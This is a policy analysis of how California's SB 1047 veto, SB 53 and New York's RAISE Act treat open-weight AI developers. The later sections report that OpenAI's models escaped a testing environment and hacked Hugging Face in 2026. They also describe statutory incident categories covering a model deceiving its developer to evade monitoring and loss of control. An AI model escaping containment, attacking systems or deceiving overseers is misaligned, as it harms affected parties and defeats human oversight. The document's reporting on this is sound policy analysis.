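In his veto message, Newsom (2024) presented the dispute as a choice between regulating models by the cost and amount of computing behind them and regulating systems by their actual risks. He thought size and cost were poor guides to danger because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. A law aimed only at the largest models, he argued, could give the public "a false sense of security".

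He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether it was used in high-risk settings, in critical decisions or with sensitive data. Finally, he wanted rules to rest on evidence, including an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not define the phrase, which presumably means a study of how their abilities are developing.

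Newsom vetoed the bill but still supported regulating AI. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for safety protocols and severe consequences for bad actors. Unlike opponents who wanted to leave regulation to the federal government, he thought California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Newsom did not mention open source or open weights in his veto message. He also did not mention shutdown, modified copies or liability, which most of the open-source complaints had been about.

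Newsom's point about basic functions is only partly right. SB 1047 put no duties on someone who used a covered model to sort email. Mowshowitz replied that the bill did not restrict functions and concerned only whether a model was safe to release. But a developer that built a very large model for harmless purposes would still have had to test it and pay for audits.

### The "chilling effect" remark and the campaign for a veto

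On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom had given a different account of his doubts while speaking with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, at its conference in San Francisco. Lazzaro quotes him as saying that SB 1047 was difficult because of its possible "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) also quotes him as saying of AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that". Mowshowitz reported that the bill's chance of becoming law fell from 46% to 20% that day on the betting site Polymarket.

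Eight California Democrats in Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, had already urged Newsom to veto the bill in a letter on 15 August, before it reached the Assembly floor. They admitted that it was unusual for them to comment on state legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. In the letter, quoted by Roll Call, they called methods for assessing AI safety "still in their infancy" and criticised the bill for concentrating on hypothetical disasters instead of harms such as deepfakes. They also stressed its likely effect on open-source software. Nancy Pelosi and Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, also opposed the bill.

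Lofgren had made the evidence argument specifically about open weights. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats, she cited a July report from a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The report advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for now.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, answered the eight Democrats in *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi argued that waiting for perfect information made no sense, especially since leading companies had already promised the White House to do similar testing. On open source, Gandhi pointed to the narrowed shutdown duty and the rule that passed responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. This fairly answered the complaint about kill switches, but not the one about cheaper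 fine-tuning.

After the bill passed, opponents urged the governor to veto it. The September open letter, *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, put open source first, arguing that the bill would stifle its development and have a "chilling effect" on investment. On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent a longer list of complaints, including liability "regardless of culpability", customer checks by cloud companies and kill switches. The complaints about culpability and kill switches did not match the bill's final text.

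### Did open-source objections cause the veto?

Newsom's September remark is the best evidence that the open-source objections mattered. While he was still deciding on the bill, he publicly raised the subject himself and singled out open-source developers among those the bill might discourage. We can infer that he vetoed the bill for this reason, but his veto message doesn't directly support that inference.

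The wording of the veto message points more clearly to another of Lofgren's arguments. Her August letter supported regulation "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used exactly the same words in the message when he praised federal work on AI. In September he had also said he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, as she had urged Wiener to do. His staff may have taken the phrase from her or from someone else, but the match suggests that her argument about evidence reached him. The phrase "chilling effect", which appears in both the message and the open letter, is much weaker evidence of influence because lawyers and lobbyists use it routinely.

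Commercial motives are also plausible. Newsom's first substantive point in his veto message was that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Meta and Google together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state in the first half of 2024, though this covered dozens of other policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against a recall. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's sponsors, blamed the industry's "enduring power and influence". These facts show that companies had access and an interest in the outcome, but not that their money caused the veto.

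Public opinion probably did not push Newsom towards a veto. In an AI Policy Institute poll that Dean Ball helped word, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. But few voters care much about the subject, so a veto carried little political risk.

Andrew Ng gave campaigners for openness much of the credit for the veto. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* he thanked Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, among others, but also the investors Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha. Days before the veto, Newsom suggested that the decision could go either way, telling the Los Angeles Times that with such bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was".

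Open-source objections therefore probably contributed to the veto, but they were connected to a broader worry about California's lead in AI. Newsom might well have vetoed even a version that completely exempted open-weight models.

### Where Newsom's reasoning leads

Acting on Newsom's argument about small models would have hurt many open-weight developers. One way for legislators to do so would have been to set a lower threshold for specialised models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At the prices assumed earlier, 10^23 FLOP costs about $139,000. A university laboratory can afford that, and academic biologists often publish their models' weights.

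Legislators could instead cover any model that scores high on tests of dangerous capabilities. A small developer would then not know before training whether the law would apply, as under the March 2024 text of SB 1047.

By 2026 Newsom's premise looked stronger, since developers could build very capable models with less than 10^26 FLOP. But this supports covering more models, and the veto kept SB 1047's duties from applying even to the large ones.

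A rule based on deployment would affect different people. A hospital that used a downloaded model to decide which patients to treat first would have to check that the model was safe for that purpose. This makes sense for mistakes in diagnosis, because the hospital knows its patients and the model's developer does not. The rule would also relieve companies that publish weights of duties they say they cannot fulfil.

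| Rule | Company that publishes a very large model | Laboratory that publishes a small, dangerous biology model | Hospital that runs a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Main duties | None | None |
| Extended to dangerous small models | Main duties | Main duties | None |
| Based on deployment | None | None | Main duties |

The deployment rule works badly for the harms that SB 1047 addressed. Someone who downloads a model to plan an attack will not do a risk assessment first, and the attack is already a crime. Mowshowitz based his case against the veto mainly on this point, arguing that only the developer can prevent such misuse, and only before publishing the weights. His argument is strongest for models that can help with an attack, but for most others a rule about use may do more good.

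Small users also had reason to be wary of regulation based on how AI is used. Ball said California already required prospective government contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and he feared that similar paperwork would spread. Samuel Hammond, another policy writer, predicted that the bill's opponents would regret rejecting a narrow law.

AB 2013, which Newsom signed the same month he vetoed SB 1047, requires anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians to publish a summary of its training data. It has no compute threshold and no exception for open models, and it also covers anyone who substantially modifies a system, including by fine-tuning. This duty is far lighter than a safety audit but applies to many more people. A hobbyist who would have had no duties under SB 1047 may have to publish a summary under AB 2013.

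### Was the message sincere?

Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for covering too few models, since Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. In September Newsom had worried about the effect on small developers, but he then objected that the bill left out small models. Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although a law covering small models would burden them most.

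The two positions are compatible because a law can miss dangerous small models and also discourage useful large ones. Newsom made both complaints in the same sentence of his veto message. But if coverage was his main concern, it is hard to explain why he did not ask for wider coverage while Wiener was still amending the bill.

Critics of SB 1047 defended the veto on its stated grounds. Ng thought the bill would have raised costs without making anyone safer, and welcomed Newsom's call for evidence-based regulation. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren said any framework for AI risk should rest on "empirical data". Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions" from American policymakers.

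Mowshowitz also looked for the bill's effect in share prices. He reasoned that if SB 1047 had threatened AI development, shares in companies such as Nvidia should have risen on 17 September, when a veto became more likely, and on the first trading day after the veto. He saw no substantial movement on either day. This is evidence against a catastrophic effect, but the test could not have detected a moderate one. If investors thought the law would cut Nvidia's value by 2%, a fall of 26 percentage points in its chance of passing should have raised the share price by only about 0.5%, well within the normal movement of a single day. The test also provides little evidence about open-weight developers, because most have no publicly traded shares.

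### The Working Group's report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to help the state design better rules. Li had opposed SB 1047 and asked for a policy that would "empower open-source development", according to CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024).

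The three led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft in March 2025 and its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. Joseph Gonzalez, a senior adviser, had written in the open letter that SB 1047 would "kill open-source development of models". The outside reviewers included Ion Stoica, who had signed the same letter, but also Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had campaigned for the bill. The group took no position on specific legislation.

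Bommasani and colleagues partly agreed with Newsom about thresholds. They advised against using training compute alone, because it is a weak guide to risk and does not reflect how widely people use a model, but they thought it could serve as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look. They were also wary of measures of company size such as headcount, since a small company like DeepSeek can build a very influential model. They found tests of dangerous abilities and measures of impact more promising, though harder to apply. Impact is especially hard to measure for open-weight models, because developers may not know who uses their models.

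Newsom's expert group asked for less certain evidence than many opponents of SB 1047 had. It wanted lawmakers to consider simulations, projections and the history of other industries as well as harm that had already happened. It pointed out that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm. Newsom had vetoed the bill partly for lack of evidence, but nine months later the group reported that evidence had grown since the veto for one kind of risk the bill addressed, AI's usefulness for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI's o3 model, for instance, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one test.

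They said that open weights help innovation, competition, privacy and science but may make models easier for malicious people to misuse. They recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, as many defenders of open models had, and warned against confusing openness with transparency. In a 2024 index of 14 major developers, however, those that published weights were more transparent on average, particularly about how they built their models.

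The group mainly recommended more public disclosure about training data, safety, security, testing before release and the effects of models in use. Disclosure about safety and testing suits open-weight developers fairly well, because they can provide it before they lose control of the weights. Developers scored only 15% on the index for effects in use, and the group suggested asking the sites that host models to report download counts. This would shift some of the work to companies like Hugging Face, but download counts would not show what people do with the models.

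The group also wanted outsiders to check what companies disclosed. SB 1047 would have required yearly audits, but the group focused on legal protection for independent researchers, who risk bans or lawsuits under some companies' terms of service. Open weights remove part of this problem, because a company cannot cut off a researcher who has already downloaded the model.

In a footnote, the group wrote that policymakers may want different duties for a model's first developer and for those who later modify it, and that dealing with modified versions is essential to keeping rules proportionate. It did not propose how to divide responsibility between them. Many people who commented on the draft raised the governance of open and closed models, which the group listed among the topics outside its scope.

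## SB 53: disclosure duties for open-weight developers

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and public computing. On 9 July, three weeks after the Working Group's final report, Wiener announced amendments that would turn it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies, according to his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

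SB 53 does not forbid any release, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden those that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a company that finds its model could help someone make a biological weapon may still publish the weights, as long as it discloses its assessment and its own published rules allow the release. The act has no exemption for open-source models.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the act into practice, explains this approach as a response to uncertainty. The state first requires companies to produce evidence, because rules made too early may entrench the wrong precautions and waiting too long may leave people exposed. The Reason Foundation also prefers disclosure to approval before release, because disclosure leaves room for experiment. The approach is riskier for open weights than for hosted models,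 because a rule made after release comes too late for copies already downloaded.

### A large company publishes a frontier model

A company that has $2 billion in yearly revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a large frontier developer under SB 53. If it wants to publish the model's weights, it must already have a frontier AI framework on its website. The enacted text in AGORA lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors, and how it reviews these measures when deciding whether to deploy.

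Under SB 53, a company chooses its own thresholds and precautions, but it must then follow them. If its framework rules out publishing the weights of any model that gives novices serious help with biological weapons, publishing such a model violates the act. The act places no limits on release beyond those in the company's own framework.

A company can also rewrite its own rules. If it materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Read literally, this would let it relax a rule on 1 June, publish the weights on 2 June and explain the change on 1 July. The report it has to publish with the model might reveal the change earlier, but the act does not require the company to wait for a reaction before releasing the weights. Public criticism in July could still lead a company to withdraw a hosted model, but it could not recall weights that others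 had already downloaded.

Until release, the company has to protect the weights as its framework describes. This part of the framework covers only "unreleased model weights", so publishing a model does not breach it, and the company has no duty to secure copies that others download. But a company that retrained a model above the compute threshold to test its worst-case risks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would have to cover those private versions in its security practices even after publishing the ordinary one.

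The company must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys the model. Deploying means making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which almost exactly describes posting weights on a public hub. The definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company could first send the weights to a few outside testers without a report. It might argue that the exception also covers a public download under a research-only licence, but a court would probably not accept that a release to everyone was mainly for evaluation.

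The report must give the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use, which for an open-weight model would mostly be the terms of its licence. A large developer must also summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. A model card, the document developers already tend to publish with their weights, is enough if it contains all this. The company may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

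SB 53 does not require a developer to test its model with the safeguards removed, but a summary that covered only the model with its safeguards intact could still mislead readers. The act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that knew its safeguards were easy to remove and advertised them as permanent would have trouble using that defence.

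If the company also uses the model internally, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use, normally every three months. This duty applies whether or not the company has published the weights.

Penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million each, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. They apply to missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. At the prices used earlier, the cheapest training run above 10^26 FLOP costs about $139 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.7% of that cost. SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10% of the training cost for a first violation, but only if it caused harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 allows a penalty for breaching the framework even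 if nobody was harmed.

SB 53 does not make a developer liable for the damage its model causes, but it leaves other law in place. Victims could still sue for negligence and use the framework and transparency report to show what the developer knew when it published the weights.

### Harm from a copy the developer cannot see

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act defines four kinds of incident:

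- unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

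The definition of deception hardly fits a downloaded copy, because the developer is not monitoring it. "Loss of control" is harder to interpret. An open-weight developer gives up control of every copy at release, so the phrase, read very literally, might cover any later injury. A court would more likely ask whether the model had escaped the control of the person running it. The act's definition of catastrophic risk supports this reading because it refers to a model evading the control of "its frontier developer or user".

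Suppose someone outside the company fine-tunes its published model and uses the model's expert-level advice to release a pathogen, seriously injuring 60 people. This exceeds the catastrophic-risk threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The modified copy probably still counts as a frontier model. If publishing the weights materially contributed to the attack, the company must report the incident once it discovers the connection.

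A developer could argue that a retrained copy of its model is no longer one of "its frontier models", the phrase that limits the reporting duty. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September, quotes a request from the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups that developers' obligations not extend to models "substantially modified by unaffiliated parties". The Legislature did not add this exclusion. A cautious company would report, since the form requires little more than a date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law.

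If a stranger modified a company's open-weight model and used it in an attack that injured 30 people, the company would probably have to report the incident only if the changes to the weights were "unauthorized", a term the act does not define. The changes would be authorised under a licence that lets anyone modify the model for any purpose, but arguably not under one that forbids removing safeguards or building weapons. A developer that tries to restrict dangerous uses could therefore have to report more incidents than one that allows any use.

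The cyberattack used earlier to illustrate SB 1047, in which a stranger did $600 million of damage to an electricity network, would also fall outside the reporting duty if it injured nobody, because the damage is below $1 billion. The act also counts a cyberattack towards catastrophic risk only if the model carried it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or evaded the control of its developer or user. In this example, the stranger was directing the attack.

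A developer has to report only the incidents it discovers, and the act does not require it to monitor for them. Its framework must describe how it identifies incidents, but an open-weight developer could write that it relies on news reports and messages from users. Without a hosting company's logs, it may never learn that its model was involved in an incident. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office is required to review only developers' reports.

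The trade groups had raised this problem in a July letter, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for the 16 July hearing. They called it infeasible for a developer to report incidents involving a system it does not control. Requiring developers to report only the incidents they discover answers much of that objection, but it may also leave the state with the least information about the models that are hardest to withdraw.

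### The shorter list below the revenue line

A frontier developer with $500 million or less in revenue has far less to do.

| Duty | Large frontier developer | Other frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise catastrophic risk assessments in that report | Yes | No |
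| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Give those staff an anonymous internal channel | Yes | No |
| Face the act's civil penalty of up to $1 million | Yes | No |

A start-up publishing a frontier model could meet the reporting requirement with a one-page model card. It would not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities or say whether it had done so.

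The $1 million penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that published no report would not face it. The Attorney General might instead rely on California's general unfair competition law, under which breaking another statute can count as an unlawful business practice. Employees can sue a developer of any size for retaliation. For a small open-weight developer, though, the act is close to a voluntary code that lists a few required disclosures.

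### What legislators removed in September 2025

The 5 September amendments cut back much of what the committee had approved in July. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the cuts to technology industry lobbying. Most of the changes helped all large developers, and some helped companies with closed models more than those that publish weights.

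| Text after the July committee amendments | Enacted text | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|
| Duties could extend to any foundation model of a large developer | Only models above 10^26 FLOP | Large companies that publish smaller open-weight models |
| Any unauthorised access to, change to or theft of weights was an incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Companies with closed models, and publishers with restrictive licences |
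| A loss of control that only damaged property was an incident | Only death or bodily injury counts | All developers |
| Reaching a danger threshold for the first time was an incident | Dropped | All developers |
| The transparency report explained why the company decided to deploy | Summaries of assessments only | All large developers, especially those publishing weights |
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | Dropped | All large developers |
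| The Attorney General could redefine who was covered | A state department advises the Legislature | All large developers |
| Penalties of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million at most | All large developers |
| Whistleblower protection included contractors | Employees only | All developers |

The first change was probably the most useful to open-weight developers. Under the July text, a company that had trained one very large model could exclude its small models from its safety protocol only if they posed no material catastrophic risk, and it had to explain how it decided this. OpenAI would have had to either exclude gpt-oss on those grounds or publish a full transparency report for it. Under the enacted text, a company can release any number of models below 10^26 FLOP without mentioning them.

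Supporters lost two provisions that would have been particularly valuable for open weights, though neither would have stopped a release. One would have required a developer to tell the state when a model first reached one of the developer's own danger thresholds, which could have given officials some warning before an irreversible release. The other would have required a developer to explain publicly why it was deploying a model, including by releasing its weights, and the limits of its assessments.

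Removing the Attorney General's power to redefine coverage was of limited benefit to small open-weight developers, because the July text already barred the Attorney General from extending coverage to poorly funded developers, or those well behind the frontier, without a new law. The power was mainly a threat to well-funded companies that expected to stay just outside the definition.

Open-weight developers also lost some protection. In the July version, the clause on monitoring for incidents applied only "to the extent that the foundation model is controlled by the large developer". The enacted clause on identifying incidents has no such limit, although it requires much less detail. The enacted law omits the shutdown disclosure, which had a similar limit.

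In the same amendments, legislators added an exclusion from catastrophic risk for information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a smaller open model, which SB 1047 would have allowed.

Compliance is difficult to check without audits. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the state would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". Open weights make part of the checking easier, because any researcher with enough hardware can repeat a test on the published model and compare the result with the company's summary. But researchers cannot see whether the company followed its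 framework before release.

### Positions on SB 53

Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz were among the best-known opponents of SB 1047, but the committee's July and September 2025 lists of supporters and opponents of its successor, SB 53, include none of them. Their absence is weak evidence that SB 53 alarmed them less, since companies can also lobby privately or through trade associations.

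Anthropic, which had never fully endorsed SB 1047, registered its support for SB 53 between the two hearings. It told the committee that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and other leading companies already did, and that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety work and disclosures.

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition said in July that it "greatly" appreciated the new approach compared with SB 1047, but it still wanted changes, including at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. It also complained that the bill overlooked small developers of powerful models, citing the Chinese open-weight developer DeepSeek. That is a fair criticism of the revenue threshold, but meeting it would have placed heavier duties on the kind of developer that open-source advocates had wanted to protect.

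The Chamber of Progress, which opposed SB 53 outright, objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that the bill did not contain, apparently repeating a complaint about SB 1047.

Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 from its first week and called it an attempt to strangle AI, later served on the advisory group for the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on how to make SB 53 work, though this role does not imply that he endorsed the law. OpenAI changed its position further. It had opposed SB 53, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law.

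### The first year in force

The act has applied since January 2026, but it has had little chance to affect open releases because perhaps no open-weight model has crossed the compute threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimated that the act's main duties cover five to eight companies, and named Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among them.

The clearest examples of how a framework might treat open release predate the act's duties. In February 2025, Meta voluntarily published a framework under which it would hold back a model it rated high risk until it had reduced the risk. OpenAI measured gpt-oss against its own risk levels before releasing the model that August. Both companies made release depend on what the model could do, as SB 53 expects a framework to do. Since the act does not set risk levels, another company could choose much more permissive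 ones.

The most prominent test of SB 53 involved a closed-model developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, the main host of open weights. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The September 2025 amendments may explain why. The July 2025 text counted a loss of control that damaged property, but the enacted text requires death or bodily injury unless the harm is catastrophic or the model deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

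Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including through a model acting on its own without a user's request. The definition did not require anyone to have been hurt, so it might well have covered the hack.

OpenAI then called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). If legislators respond by extending the disclosure duty to incidents that injure nobody, they will have to decide whether the wider duty covers modified copies of published models, which they left open in 2025.

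Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 and subpoenaed the company around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. By mid-November he had sued, arguing that OpenAI's lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). Weak safeguards alone do not violate SB 53, so to win a penalty under the act, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke its own framework, misled the public, or failed to publish or report something the act required.

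Incident reports are confidential, and the state's first anonymised summary of them is not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many developers have filed one or whether any report concerned a downloaded model. As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53, though one would take precedence if Congress passed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

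## The RAISE Act: from a release prohibition to disclosure

New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to SB 53, but the legislature first passed a version with the kind of rule that open-weight developers had feared most in SB 1047. The June 2025 text barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul's amendment removed the ban nine months before the law's new effective date.

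### The ban on unreasonably risky releases

Under the June text, published by the New York State Senate, a large developer deploying a frontier model first had to implement a written safety protocol, publish a redacted copy, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place against critical harm. In its testing, the developer had to consider whether modifying the model or combining it with other software would raise the risk. Deploying included making a model available to others for modification or copying, so publishing the weights counted as deployment.

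As under SB 1047, a company might have been allowed to host a model behind filters but not to publish its weights. The ban on deployment also covered the developer's own use of the model, except for training, development, evaluation or legal compliance. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a clause-by-clause reading by a supporter, took deployment to mean only giving outsiders access, but the bill's definition begins with "to use".

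New York left out most of the duties that SB 1047 would have kept in force after release. The June text did not include a shutdown duty, yearly audits, a rule about tracing a model's actions, or a separate duty of care over modified copies. The cybersecurity plan covered only models within the developer's control. An open-weight developer would still have had to review its protocol every year and report safety incidents it learned of.

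The RAISE Act also defined critical harm more narrowly than California's bill, as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that committed a serious crime "with no meaningful human intervention". The earlier example of a $600 million attack on an electricity network would not have qualified, because the damage was too small and a person directed the attack. However, unlike SB 1047, the June text had no exclusion for information that people could find elsewhere.

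New York's Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 1047 would have allowed the same maximums for a model that cost $100 million to train, but its penalties rose with the cost of training. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum first penalty would have been $100 million in California and $10 million in New York. New York's bill was stricter in that its penalties did not depend on any harm. A company that published an unreasonably dangerous model could have owed $10 million even if nobody misused it.

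The reporting rule might have caused open-weight developers more trouble than the ban. Safety incidents included "malicious use" of a model's weights and the critical failure of controls on modifying a model, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. If someone modified a published model so that it no longer refused harmful requests, a control had arguably failed. A developer that had predicted this in its protocol could have argued that the event showed no increase in risk.

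A developer could pass its duties to someone else only by transferring all its intellectual property rights in the model. An ordinary open licence does not do this, because the developer keeps the copyright and only gives others permission to use the work. If the developer gave up its rights by putting the weights in the public domain, there would be no single recipient to take over its duties.

### Harm by someone who downloads the model

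The June text limited a developer's responsibility for other people's actions more explicitly than SB 1047 had. When another person inflicted the harm, it counted as resulting from the developer's activities only if:

- those activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing it about
- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them
- "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols" could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm

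Because this test was part of the definition of critical harm, it also limited which risks could make a release unlawful.

The second condition could have mattered most for open weights. Suppose two million people download a model, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of using it for an attack that kills 1,000 people. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − 10^−7)^2,000,000 ≈ 18%.

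Many judges would consider an 18% chance of 1,000 deaths unreasonable. But if "probable" means more likely than not, an attack is not a probable consequence of the release, and the harm would not count. A judge might have rejected that strict reading, because courts have often used similar phrases for results that a sensible person would have foreseen. The drafters may also have wanted the rule to cover some unlikely catastrophes.

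Under the third condition, a developer could have argued that it could not reasonably have prevented the harm because no design or safeguard would have survived a determined fine-tuner. The state could have answered that keeping the weights private is itself a security measure, which would have made almost any harm from an open release preventable. It could also have answered that the developer should have filtered dangerous material out of the training data, but that argument would have required evidence that filtering works for the kind of knowledge involved.

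The ban would therefore have affected open-weight models in the same way as SB 1047's, by making the legality of a release depend partly on what strangers were likely to do with the weights. Developers would have had better defences in New York, especially against claims about human-directed hacking, but the risk of a biological attack with a modified model would still have made some releases unlawful.

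### Positions on the bill

By Mowshowitz's count, the June text passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, circulated a memo against the RAISE Act and reportedly phoned legislators before the votes. Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress called the bill "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". This was a great exaggeration, since the duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models.

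A coalition letter on the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* page complained of "unworkable burdens on technology developers". The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected more specifically that the Attorney General would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an "unreasonable risk". A court would have made the final decision, but the Attorney General would have chosen when to sue. A company deciding whether to publish its weights might have kept them private to avoid a lawsuit.

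Supporters emphasised biological weapons. In a statement on the New York State Senate's website, Senator Gounardes cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. That model was closed, but the concern is at least as serious for published weights, which their developer cannot withdraw. Mowshowitz thought the bill too weak on its own and joked that Meta could comply with a protocol promising to publish weights without any tests, but such a protocol would not have complied because the bill required a detailed description of the developer's testing procedure.

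### What Hochul's amendment changed

Hochul began negotiations with a text nearly identical to SB 53, and legislators then won back some stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the original bill on 19 December, about a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she called the result "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026, and she signed it in March.

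| Provision | June 2025 text | Amended act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguards | Developer must have appropriate ones | Large developer must follow its own framework | Same as the amended act |
| Test for harm by other people | Three conditions | Model must "materially contribute" | Same as the amended act |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
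| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes, for large frontier developers | No |
| Agency with broad power to make rules | No | Yes | No |

Ending the release ban helped open-weight developers far more than the other changes did. A company can now publish a model that it considers dangerous if its own framework allows this and it makes the required disclosures. The amendments also removed the causation test, but developers lost little, because the act now uses its definition of catastrophic risk to determine what they must assess and report, not whether they may publish.

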